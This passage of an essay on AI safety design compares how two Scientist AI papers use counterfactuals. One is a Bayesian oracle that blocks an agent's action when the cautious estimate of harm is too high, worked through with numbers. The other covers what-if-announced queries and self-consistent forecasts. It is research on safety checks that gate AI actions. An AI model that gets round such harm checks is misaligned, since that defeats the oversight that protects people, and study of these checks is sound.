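Heitzig associates this approach with two papers from the Scientist AI programme, but both use counterfactuals differently. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how likely harm would be if an AI agent took a proposed action. A safety check blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Blocking it doesn't make the estimate wrong, because the estimate is only about what would happen if the agent took the action.

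Their check chooses cautiously among theories of the world. It multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the risk estimate from the theory with the largest product. If one theory has a plausibility of 0.9 and puts the risk at 1 per cent, while another has a plausibility of 0.1 and puts it at 50 per cent, the products are 0.009 and 0.05. The check therefore uses 50 per cent, although the weighted average is about 6 per cent. The paper proves that, with enough independent data, the estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The proof does not require anyone to erase the answer.

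Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, come closer to the founder's problem. They draw on earlier work on oracles, but their training questions are what-if-announced queries, which ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for various values of q. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers are accurate. The question about a world where nobody reads the answer goes back to Armstrong and O'Rourke.

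What-if-announced queries reveal all three of the founder's self-consistent forecasts, but someone still has to choose one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the choice could ignore the consequences, for instance by taking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to one half, the founder would get 0.8, the one forecast of the three that a small error can push in either direction.
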